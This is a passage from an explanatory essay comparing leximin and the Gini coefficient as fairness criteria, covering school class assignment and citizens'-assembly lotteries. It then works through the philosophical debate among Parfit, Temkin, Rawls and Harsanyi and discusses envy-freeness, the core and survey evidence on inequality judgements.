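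Waxman and colleagues also tested the methods on random friendship networks in which each person ranks five others, and averaged the results over 100 networks of each size. Annealing reached slightly higher minimums in small networks but did worse as the networks grew, while the climb stayed consistent.

### Did a higher minimum go with a lower Gini coefficient?

Waxman and colleagues conclude that leximin "consistently provides a low Gini Coefficient". The climb from KaHIP's division has the lowest coefficient in Schools 2 and 3, and in School 1 it is only 0.001 above the lowest. But this result comes from one search method with a good starting point, so it doesn't show that the two criteria generally agree.

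Comparing the results within each school shows how often leximin and the Gini coefficient agree. In 15 pairs of results the minimums differ, so leximin ranks the result with the higher minimum first. In six of these pairs, that result also has the higher Gini coefficient, so the coefficient ranks it second. For example, in School 2, KaHIP's division has a minimum of 0 and a coefficient of 0.084, while the division found by annealing from it has a minimum of 4 and a coefficient of 0.089. Choosing by the coefficient would therefore select KaHIP's division, in which at least one pupil has no listed friend.

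This reversal occurs only because the annealing result has a lower total. Multiplying each coefficient by the average gives the absolute Gini coefficient, which is 0.97 for KaHIP and 0.95 for the annealing result, so the gaps between pupils are slightly smaller under annealing.

The same effect explains much of the apparent link between leximin and low coefficients. In Schools 1 and 2, every result from a KaHIP start has a lower coefficient and a much higher average than every result from a random start. In School 2, the absolute coefficient is about 0.85 for the climb from KaHIP's division but 0.51 for annealing from a random start. The annealing result has the smallest gaps of all five, but its average is only 5, so its ordinary coefficient is the highest.

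Gini welfare, which directly rewards a high average, is highest for KaHIP's own division in Schools 2 and 3, though in School 3 that division beats the climb only narrowly, by 11.24 to 11.21. In School 1, the climb scores higher, by 2.27 to 2.23. Using Gini welfare as the compromise would therefore have left at least one pupil in School 2 friendless.

Some of the published figures are doubtful, however. In School 2, the reported total for the climb from KaHIP's division is 1,630, which gives an average of 11.16 for 146 pupils, but the reported average is 11.27. Three of the Gini values for School 1 are lower than the standard formula can produce. One is for the climb from KaHIP's division, which has a minimum of 1 and a total of 319. The most equal profile with that minimum and total has one pupil with one friend, 60 with two and 66 with three. The differences between all pairs of pupils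 add up to 4,152, so the coefficient is at least 4,152/(127 × 319) = 0.102, but the table gives 0.096. The other two are the annealing values, 0.133 and 0.095, which should be at least 0.137 and 0.103.

Waxman and colleagues do not give their formula for the Gini coefficient or publish the full utility profiles, so readers can't recalculate the coefficients. Without the profiles, readers also can't tell which of two results leximin would rank higher when both have the same minimum utility. The smallest of the six disagreements, 0.101 against 0.100 in School 2, could easily be due to rounding or method.

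The experiment compares only the divisions that the searches found, which may not be the best by any criterion. None of the methods tried to minimise the Gini coefficient, so the results do not show what a school would get by doing so. With only three schools, it is also uncertain how often a guarantee for the worst-off pupil would require as little sacrifice elsewhere.

### Citizens' assemblies

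Selecting a citizens' assembly allows a cleaner comparison, because total utility cannot change. A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly chosen residents who discuss a question of public policy. Organisers send out thousands of invitations, and the people who accept form a pool of n volunteers. An algorithm then divides the pool into k people who serve and n − k who do not. The panel must meet quotas so that it resembles the population. *Sortition* (Procaccia, 2025) gives the example of Climate Assembly UK, which chose 110 of 1,727 volunteers and considered seven characteristics, including age, education and concern about climate change.

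If a volunteer's utility is 1 when chosen and 0 otherwise, every panel of k people from n volunteers gives k ones and n − k zeros. Leximin therefore ranks all panels equally, and each has a Gini coefficient of 1 − k/n. Only the lottery used to choose a panel can be more or less fair, so the relevant utility is each volunteer's probability of selection.

Every panel has k members, so these probabilities always add up to k and their average is k/n under every lottery. Because the total is fixed, levelling down is impossible, and leximin and the Gini coefficient can disagree about two distributions only if their Lorenz curves cross.

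*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with five volunteers and three seats. Alice and Ciara are young women, Dan is a young man, Bob is an old man and Ella is an old woman. The panel needs two young members and one old one, including at least one man and one woman. Five panels meet these quotas. The table compares leximin with Legacy, an older algorithm.

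| | Alice | Bob | Ciara | Dan | Ella | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legacy** | 7/12 | 2/3 | 7/12 | 5/6 | 1/3 | 0.144 |
| **Leximin** | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.067 |

(The paper's supplement gives Dan ½ under Legacy, but the probabilities of the four panels that include Dan add up to 5/6.)

Bob and Ella compete for one seat, so at least one of them must have a probability of ½ or less. The three young volunteers compete for two seats, so treating them equally gives each a probability of ⅔. The leximin lottery gives Bob and Ella ½ each and the young volunteers ⅔ each. Its Lorenz curve is nowhere below that of any other lottery that meets the quotas, so it also has the lowest Gini coefficient among them.

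Real quotas overlap in more complicated ways, and finding even one panel that satisfies them is NP-hard. Flanigan and colleagues use a method similar to the one for lotteries over groupings. It starts with a few valid panels and finds the lottery over them with the highest minimum probability. It then weights each volunteer by how much raising that person's probability would help, searches for the valid panel with the highest total weight, and adds it. Once no panel would raise the minimum, the algorithm fixes the probabilities that cannot rise and continues with the remaining volunteers. An optimal lottery never needs more than n + 1 panels. The calculation took between a second and 67 minutes for ten real assemblies.

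In nine of the ten assemblies, Legacy gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected, especially people with several characteristics that were common in the pool. Under leximin, the lowest probability was between 26% and 65% of the average probability, k/n. In the median assembly, 46% of volunteers had a lower probability under Legacy than anyone had under leximin.

The Gini coefficient also fell in nine of the ten assemblies, by 5 to 16 percentage points, with a median of 12. It hardly changed in the tenth, where the quotas were loose. The largest drop, from 59% to 43%, was in an assembly that chose 30 of 321 volunteers. The lowest probability that any volunteer there had of being chosen rose from at most 0.03% to 4.7%, compared with an average of 9.3%.

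The total is the same in each comparison, so a larger total cannot explain these lower coefficients, though it could in the schools. But Legacy picks people one at a time and aims only to meet the quotas, so outperforming it on both measures is a modest test. Flanigan and colleagues show that their method can also minimise the Gini coefficient directly, and comparing leximin with that version would be more informative.

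A fixed total also means that one volunteer can gain probability only at the expense of others, and leximin does not limit how much a single person can gain. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, point out that volunteers can exploit this by guessing which characteristics are scarce in the pool and falsely claiming to have them, which can raise their own probability to as much as 1.

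Baharav and Flanigan instead propose minimising the sum of two ratios: the highest probability divided by the average, and the average divided by the lowest. In the example with five volunteers, this sum is 3.19 for Legacy and 2.31 for leximin. In most of the real assemblies they examined, the lottery with the lowest sum came close to both the highest possible minimum probability and the lowest possible maximum.

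Very different lotteries can give everyone the same chance of being selected. Suppose A, B, C and D volunteer for two seats, with no quotas. Tossing a coin between the panels AB and CD gives each volunteer a ½ chance of a seat, and so does drawing one of the six possible pairs at random. Leximin ranks the two lotteries equally and the Gini coefficient is 0 for both, but under the coin toss A and C can never serve together. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) address this problem by making the choice of panel as random as possible.

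## The ethical case for and against each criterion

Leximin and the Gini coefficient sometimes favour different ways of dividing pupils into school classes. Which division is better depends on why the distribution of utility matters, and moral philosophers disagree about that.

*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995) begins with an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A family has two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful disability. They can move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city, so anyone who cares only about the total benefit chooses the suburb. Parfit's main point is that someone could choose the city for two different reasons. They may want the children's lives to be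 less unequal, or they may think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off.

Utilitarians care only about the sum of utilities. Egalitarians, in Parfit's sense, believe that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others, and the Gini coefficient is one measure of this inequality. Prioritarians believe that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, whether or not anybody else is better off. Leximin resembles prioritarianism but is more extreme, because it puts even the smallest benefit to the worst-off person before any benefit to people who are better off.

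Few people care about equality alone. Parfit compares three outcomes for the same population:

| Outcome | Average | G | Lowest utility | Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 150 | 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Half at 199, half at 200 | 199.5 | 0.001 | 199 | 199.25 |
| Half at 101, half at 200 | 150.5 | 0.164 | 101 | 125.75 |

Someone who cared only about equality would rank the top row first, and a utilitarian would rank it last. Parfit expects most egalitarians to rank it second, because they also want people to be well off. They would put the middle row first, because it is almost as equal as the top row and has a much higher average. The bottom row would come last, because it is much less equal than the top row and its average is barely higher. Leximin and Gini welfare both give this order.

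They disagree when the comparison is closer. Suppose the alternative to 150 for everyone is N for half the people and 200 for the others. A utilitarian prefers the alternative if N is above 100. Gini welfare favors it only if N is above 133⅓, and leximin only if N is at least 150. Parfit thinks egalitarians may find it hard to choose when N is, say, between 120 and 150, and that they can defend an answer only by saying that it seems right. A formula gives an exact answer, but its exactness is not a reason to accept that answer.

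### Inequality as a complaint

The case for the Gini coefficient is based on fairness. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin considers it unfair, and therefore bad, if some people are worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Most pupils who end up in a class without friends are worse off in this way. One can think of each person as having a complaint against everyone who is better off, as large as the gap between them. Adding up all the complaints gives the sum of the gaps in the Gini formula. Temkin's 1993 book *Inequality* analyses inequality through such complaints.

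But there are other ways to count complaints, and they do not all rank Groupings 2 and 3 the same way.

| How to count complaints | Grouping 2 | Grouping 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Against everyone better off, added up | 22 | 24 |
| Against the best-off person only, added up | 12 | 8 |
| Against the average, added up | 5 | 6 |
| Largest total complaint of one person | 12 | 24 |

Grouping 3 does better if people can complain only about their distance from the top, because three of the four people are at the top. Grouping 2 does better on the other counts.

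Complaints also give no reason to divide by the total. Temkin thinks inequality is worse when some people have 2,000 and others 1,000 than when some have 20 and others 10, because the gap is a hundred times as large. The Gini coefficient is the same in both cases, so the absolute Gini coefficient, which is not divided by the total, matches Temkin's judgement better.

Another question is whether inequality between separate communities should count. Parfit imagines a world whose two halves do not know of each other, perhaps because nobody has crossed the Atlantic yet. Either each person in one half has 100 and each person in the other has 200, or everyone has 140. An egalitarian may prefer 140 for everyone despite the lower average, but not because inequality causes envy or gives some people power over others, since it can do neither here. Someone who sees nothing wrong with the gap between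 the two halves probably objects to the effects of inequality, or to injustice within a community, rather than to inequality itself. This matters for a school because the Gini coefficient fully counts gaps between pupils in different classes.

Some egalitarians object only to how people produce an unequal outcome, a view that Parfit calls deontic. A school that gave certain children better company for no good reason would be showing favouritism. If it drew lots instead, this complaint would disappear, however unequal the result. If a pupil's only friends have moved away, no division can help, so on this view the school has done that pupil no injustice. Temkin would still call the pupil's situation unfair. Neither leximin nor the Gini coefficient can express the deontic view, because both depend only on the utility profile, not on how it came about.

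### Is levelling down good in any way?

If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in at least one respect, even when it helps nobody. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. Suppose half of all people are blind. Blinding the other half would make everyone equal in this respect, but many people find it absurd to call that an improvement in any way. The earlier school example, in which 24 pupils lose a friend and nobody gains one, is a milder case.

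The usual reply is that equality is only one value among several, so levelling down can be better in one way and still much worse overall. Parfit (2012) considers this reply insufficient because a moral theory can be wrong about what makes an outcome better or worse even if its overall verdicts are right, and the objection is that levelling down is not better in any way.

Temkin accepts that a world in which everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world in which only some are, a conclusion others find absurd. He would not blind anybody, because "equality is not all that matters". Pursuing other values alone leads to conclusions that are just as hard to accept. Maximising utility could require torturing an innocent person so that enough others each gain a tiny amount, but few conclude from this that utility has no value.

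Temkin traces the force of the objection to an assumption called the Slogan, which holds that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for nobody in any respect. The Slogan conflicts with ideas about desert. Most people who believe in desert think a world where mass murderers fare better than saints is less just than one where saints fare better, and Temkin argues that this injustice does not reduce to what is good or bad for particular individuals. Fairness between equally deserving people could be a value of the same kind.

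Drawing on the philosopher Ingmar Persson, Temkin adds that prioritarians also depart from the thinking behind the Slogan. If either a well-off or a badly-off person could gain 1, prioritarians consider the gain to the badly-off person a greater improvement, although both gains are the same size. This makes it harder for them to dismiss equality on the ground that the value of an outcome must be its value for people. But Temkin acknowledges that prioritarians, unlike egalitarians, never have to say that a change is in some way better when nobody gains from it.

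An egalitarian can reject the Slogan and still accept strong Pareto, which concerns only what is better overall. They can therefore say that Grouping 1 is fairer than Grouping 2 but that the four roommates should choose Grouping 2. This defends the Gini coefficient as a measure of one value, but not choosing the grouping with the lowest coefficient. Temkin, who thinks the main lesson of the objection is that morality has several values, would not want to defend that choice.

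### Priority without comparison

Parfit's alternative avoids the objection. He compares the badly off to people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe than people lower down. They would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a friendless pupil needs a friend just as urgently after the other pupils lose their friends.

Leximin satisfies both strong Pareto and separability. Gini welfare is not separable, because the weight it gives a person depends on how many others are better or worse off.

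The Priority View does not imply leximin, however. On this view, an extra unit of utility counts for less the better off its recipient is, just as an extra pound usually does less for a rich person than for a poor one. It still counts, so enough benefits to better-off people can outweigh a benefit to someone worse off. A weighted sum of utilities, in which the weights diminish moderately as utility rises, expresses this better than leximin. But such a sum requires a scale on which each unit is an equal benefit, whoever receives it, and Parfit explicitly assumes one. If a school can tell which pupils are worse off but not by how much, a prioritarian may have to use leximin as an approximation.

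Prioritarians must also decide what counts as being badly off. Parfit distinguishes people who are worse off in their lives as a whole from people who are worse off at the moment. In one of his examples, money can either slightly relieve a painful illness among the rich or pay for seaside holidays for the poor, and the holidays would be the greater benefit. Assigning pupils to classes raises the same question. The pupil with the fewest friends in class may have plenty of friends outside school and a happy home. If priority belongs to the pupils whose lives are going worst, counting friends in class can be the wrong way to identify them.

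### Rawls and Harsanyi behind the veil

Rawls argues for the difference principle, the model for leximin, through a thought experiment called the original position. People choose principles for their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position, talents or interests. Rawls thinks they would choose the principle that does most for the worst-off, since any of them might turn out to be the worst-off.

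The economist John Harsanyi had used the same device earlier and reached a different conclusion. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975), the people behind the veil assume that they are equally likely to be anyone and maximise their expected utility, so they choose whatever gives the highest average utility. If the four roommates did not know which of them they would be, each could expect a utility of 8 in Grouping 3 and 7 in Grouping 2, so they would choose Grouping 3. If they split the remaining probability evenly among B, C and D, they would prefer Grouping 2 only if they put the chance of being A above one half instead of at one quarter.

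Harsanyi considers it irrational to judge choices only by their worst possible outcome, as maximin does. Suppose someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The worst outcome of flying is death in a crash, so a person who follows maximin must refuse to fly, however unlikely a crash is, and for the same reason could never cross a street.

Rawls objects to relying on any probabilities, equal or not, that have no basis in evidence. Harsanyi answers that nobody can avoid using such probabilities. If someone is offered a free $100 bet on either a candidate's victory or the candidate's defeat and picks victory, they are acting as if its probability were at least one half. People who follow maximin likewise act as if the worst outcome were almost certain, whether or not they think in probabilities.

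This objection to leximin is weaker than it may seem. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, distinguishes sharply between maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and aims to defend only the first. Crossing the street is a bad test of fairness because the same person enjoys the benefits and bears the risk, whereas A gets nothing from the extra utility that B and C have in Grouping 3. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, similarly finds that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about morality rather than decision theory. Rawls's set-up reflects autonomy and reciprocity between persons, while Harsanyi's equal probabilities reflect an impersonal concern for total utility.

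One of Rawls's moral arguments appeals to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not merely as means. Giving up A's interests for a larger gain to B and C would seem to use A as a means. Harsanyi finds this forced. A hospital that gives a scarce drug to one of two patients does not use the other's body or property for anyone's benefit. And if refusing a person's important need to increase total welfare treats that person as a means, refusing it to meet someone else's trivial need should do so even more.

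Another argument starts from luck. People do not deserve their talents, and a pupil hardly deserves to have friends who are easy to place together. Parfit agrees with Rawls that nobody has a special claim to keep such advantages, but he points out that this only removes an objection to redistribution. Utilitarians can accept the same premise and redistribute to maximise total utility.

### What Harsanyi's average measures

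Harsanyi recommends averaging people's utilities rather than their numbers of friends, and these utilities reflect how much people would risk for what they want. If a pupil is indifferent between one friend for certain and a coin toss between five friends and none, then one friend has half the utility of five.

This allows a utilitarian to care a good deal about friendless pupils. If the first friend matters most, giving a friend to a pupil who has none adds more utility than giving a fifth to a pupil who has four. But in the earlier example, either 24 pupils have five friends each and the last has none, or all 25 have one. A utilitarian would choose one for everyone only if having one friend were worth more than 96% as much as having five.

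Rawls objects that attitudes to gambling have no moral significance. Harsanyi replies that the gambles a person would take only show how important different things are to them. Someone who would risk a great deal for a university education wants it very much, and that seems relevant to who should get a place. The reply is less convincing for pupils, because one child may avoid the coin toss because one friend is enough for them, and another because they find uncertainty frightening.

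### The scope of the difference principle

A school cannot simply cite Rawls in support of leximin. He intended the difference principle for basic institutions and, as Harsanyi quotes him, called maximin "a macro not a micro principle". He gave a university's treatment of its students as an example of what it does not cover. Scholars dispute its reach even in law. Freeman (2024), in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana, on Rawlsian Contractualism*, applies it to much of the law of property and contract but not to all of the law on compensation for injuries. Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana would also apply it to the parts Freeman excludes.

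Harsanyi calls the restriction "a singularly inept defense". If a doctor should not automatically give a drug to the worse-off patient, it is hard to see why a health service should do so for several hundred thousand patients, and Harsanyi asks at what number of people the principles of morality are supposed to change. However, a constitution differs from a class list in more than scale. Basic institutions shape people's prospects for their whole lives, and people can rarely opt out of them. These reasons for guaranteeing everyone a decent position apply much more weakly to spending a year in a classroom with one's second-best friend.

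### A small gain against large losses

Harsanyi's best-known objection is that the difference principle gives the worst-off person absolute priority, however much others lose. In one example, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one of them. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. The principle favours the patient with cancer. In another example, a society can use spare resources to teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or to give a person with a severe intellectual disability training that would bring only a minor satisfaction. The principle again favours the person who would benefit less.

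Harsanyi concedes that the two theories agree in most everyday situations, but he thinks the choice between them should rest on the cases where they differ, and that utilitarianism gives the better answer in all of those. The case of the friendless pupil is a reason to doubt this. When a division gives most children slightly more company by leaving one child with none, many people would not prefer it, even though the total is higher.

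It is difficult to find a moderate position that protects the worst-off from being outweighed by tiny gains to many people, but does not sacrifice everybody else to them. In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) show that if a tiny gain to well-off people can never justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off, however many people gain, then anyone who accepts a few standard conditions has to accept maximin.

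Besides a Pareto condition and the transfer principle, the proof requires replication invariance, which means that if one profile is better than another, it stays better when every person in both is replaced by the same number of identical copies. To see how these conditions combine, suppose raising a worst-off person by 1 is always worth a loss of 0.1 to each better-off person, however many there are. We start with Grouping 3, where A has 2 and the others have 10, and replace everyone with 5,000 identical copies.

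1. Raise one of the 5,000 people at 2 to 3, and take 0.1 from each of the 15,000 people at 10. By assumption, this is an improvement.
2. Spread the gain of 1 evenly over the 5,000 worst-off people, so that each has 2.0002. By the transfer principle, this is an improvement too.
3. Repeat both steps another 49 times. The 5,000 now have 2.01 each, and the 15,000 have 5.

The final profile is therefore better than the initial one, so by replication invariance, (2.01, 5, 5, 5) is better than (2, 10, 10, 10). A gain of 0.01 points for A justifies a loss of 5 for each of the other three, which is the kind of conclusion the moderate position was meant to avoid. With more copies, the gain could be arbitrarily small.

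Harsanyi can avoid the conclusion by rejecting the assumption, since utilitarians let many small gains outweigh one large loss. Gini welfare also violates the assumption. Because it satisfies the other conditions, it lets tiny gains to many people outweigh a serious loss to the worst-off when the population is large enough.

The remaining option is to give up replication invariance. Suppose an outcome's score is a weighted sum in which the worst-off person has a weight of 1, the next ½, the next ¼, and so on. The other weights always total less than 1, so gains of 0.1 each cannot make up for a loss of 1 to the worst-off, however many people gain. Yet a gain of 0.01 to the worst-off does not justify a loss of 5 to anyone near the bottom. The drawback is that copying everyone can reverse the ranking. For two people, (2, 10) scores 7 and (4, 5) scores 6.5. With two copies of each person, the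 first scores 6.75 and the second 7.875, so the second now ranks higher.

This may not matter to a school that only compares groupings of its own pupils, but it would matter if the school had to explain why the same trade-off is acceptable in a small year group and unacceptable in one twice the size. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne also look for a theory that gives the worst-off some priority without making it absolute, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, and conclude that this requires rejecting some conditions that seem plausible.

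### Is maximin egalitarian at all?

Someone who cares about equality has reason to object to a gap between any two people, but maximin ignores every gap above the bottom. This counts against the view, held by many writers, that maximin combines equality with efficiency.

A 2005 theorem by Tungodden and Vallentyne seems to answer this doubt. It assumes that Pareto improvements make an outcome more just. It also assumes that when neither of two outcomes is a Pareto improvement on the other, even after people exchange places, the more equal one is more just. Its only assumption about what counts as more equal is that a perfectly equal outcome is more equal than an unequal one. Together with consistency between judgements, these assumptions imply maximin.

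The proof compares two profiles through a third, perfectly equal one, like the earlier argument about extreme inequality aversion. In the room example, Grouping 2 is more just than Grouping 1 because everyone is better off in Grouping 2. Grouping 1 is more just than Grouping 3 because Grouping 1 is perfectly equal and Grouping 3 is not a Pareto improvement on it. Grouping 2 is therefore more just than Grouping 3.

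The argument fails once one says anything more about equality. Between the profiles (4, 4, 9, 10) and (3.9, 4.1, 4.1, 4.1), neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, even after people exchange places. The second is almost perfectly equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.009 against 0.213, so it is more just under the condition about equality. The first is more just under maximin, because its worst-off person has 4 rather than 3.9. The premises therefore support maximin only if the second profile is not the more equal one, which is hard to believe. If it is more equal, the premises contradict one another.

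The conflict arises for the Gini coefficient and for every other measure that satisfies the transfer principle and is based on relative gaps, absolute gaps or a mixture of the two. Egalitarians can respond by weighing the total against equality when neither outcome is a Pareto improvement on the other, but then they need not accept maximin. A better defence of leximin is that the worse off should have priority, though its defenders must then explain why that priority should be absolute.

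### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Both criteria assume that utilities can be compared between people. Harsanyi, who gives the fullest defence of such comparisons, argues that the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so I would have another person's preferences if I had their biology and life history. To compare our utilities, I ask how well off I would be in their situation with their tastes. For example, to judge whether a diet rich in fish is fair to the students in a dormitory, I have to consider whether they like fish, not whether I do.

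In practice we know too little to compare people's utilities without error, but Harsanyi notes that we constantly make such comparisons anyway, for example when deciding which friend needs our time most. A teacher can often tell that one child would suffer more than another from losing a friend, even though the children's lists of friends do not show this. Harsanyi grants that maximin can be a useful approximation in some practical work, such as studies of taxation, because it depends less on detailed comparisons of utility.

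### Envy and the wish to leave

The utility profile also leaves out what people could have had in another group. Li and colleagues study two standards that take this into account. A grouping is envy-free if nobody would gain by taking the place of someone in another group. It is in the core if no set of people of a permitted size would all be better off forming their own group.

| Grouping | Envy | Pairs who would rather share |
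|---|---|---|
| 1: AB, CD | A envies D; B, C and D each envy both people in the other room | A and C; B and C; B and D |
| 2: AC, BD | B envies A; C envies D | B and C |
| 3: AD, BC | A envies B and C | None |

Grouping 1, which is perfectly equal, produces the most envy, because everyone would prefer at least one other place. Grouping 2, leximin's choice, is unstable because B and C value each other at 10 and would both gain by moving in together. Only Grouping 3 is in the core. A is unhappy there, but none of the others wants to leave for A.

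Li and colleagues note that one can read the core as a standard of fairness between groups even where nobody can leave. On this reading, a set of people deserves at least what it could achieve by itself, so B and C have a legitimate complaint about Grouping 2. Leximin overrides that complaint in A's favor.

Avoiding envy can also conflict with achieving stability. Suppose 24 pupils must form two classes of 12. Twelve of them are all friends with one another. Each of the other twelve has just one friend, a different member of the first twelve. All friendships are mutual.

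| | Circle kept together | Circle split in half |
|---|---|---|
| **Friends in class, circle** | 11 each | 6 each |
| **Friends in class, others** | 0 each | 1 each |
| **Total** | 132 | 84 |
| **Gini coefficient** | 0.5 | 0.357 |
| **Envy** | All 12 others | Nobody |
| **In the core** | Yes | No |

The split puts each half of the circle in a class with its six friends from outside. Leximin, the Gini coefficient and envy-freeness all favour this division, while the total and the core favour keeping the circle together. Whether twelve close friends have a claim to stay together when this leaves twelve other children with no friends in class is a moral question, and someone who answers no has a reason to reject the core as a standard for schools.

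Sometimes no grouping meets the two standards, a practical weakness that leximin does not share. For example, four people might form a ring in which each is friends with both neighbours, and have one double room and two singles. Whoever shares the double room, two friends who each lack a friend in their room would both gain by taking it instead. Li and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever there are three or more groups, and leave open whether it can happen with two groups of nearly equal size. For two such groups and mutual friendships, they show that the division with the highest total comes close to stability, in that no permitted group could more than double the number of friends every member has.

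Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced and Fair Partitioning of Friends*, give a simple case in which envy is unavoidable. Three people sit at two tables, and one of them is friends with both of the others, who are not friends with each other. If the popular person sits alone, they envy the other two. If one of the others sits alone, that person envies the one sitting with the popular person. Li and colleagues therefore ask how much envy must be tolerated, and prove that some balanced division always keeps it below a limit that grows roughly with the square root of the group size.

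Deligkas and colleagues also study proportionality, which requires each person to get at least their total value for all their friends divided by the number of groups. With two classes, a pupil with eight friends should have at least four of them in class, while a pupil with two should have at least one. Under leximin, the first pupil is better off with three friends in class than the second is with one, but only the first has less than a proportional share. Proportional groupings need not exist either, and deciding whether a grouping meeting any of these standards exists is computationally hard in general, even for some very simple friendship networks.

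### What people choose

Harsanyi's theory implies that a person's moral judgement about a distribution should match the choice that person would make behind the veil of ignorance. To test whether the two match, Bosmans (2006), in *Measuring economic inequality and inequality aversion*, asked students to compare eight pairs of income distributions. Each student answered one of three versions of the questionnaire. The first asked which distribution was ethically better. The second asked which they would choose behind a veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of receiving each income and with their choice affecting everyone. The third presented the same distributions as lotteries that determined only the student's own income, and asked which they would choose.

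The answers had much in common, but they differed most between ethical judgements and private gambles, with choices behind the veil in between. Thinking about everyone's income therefore seems to change how people choose even when their own chances stay the same, which supports Rawls's distinction between a standard of fairness and a rule for taking risks. These results do not show that the students favoured the worst-off as strongly as Rawls does.

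In all three versions, many respondents' choices between two distributions depended partly on people whose income was the same in both. This violates separability, which leximin and additive rankings satisfy, so neither can describe these answers. Rank-weighted welfare, such as Gini welfare, can violate separability, but Bosmans found that the respondents deviated from it in a different direction than rank-weighted welfare predicts.

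The clearest pattern was that Bosmans's respondents tended to regard mixing distributions as an advantage, as when the incomes of two regions are combined into one country's distribution. Mixing would make no difference under an additive ranking, and it makes things worse under Gini welfare. Suppose everyone in one region has 5, while in another region of the same size half the people have 3 and half have 11. Gini welfare is 5 in each region but only 4.5 in the country as a whole, because combining the regions adds gaps between people from different regions.
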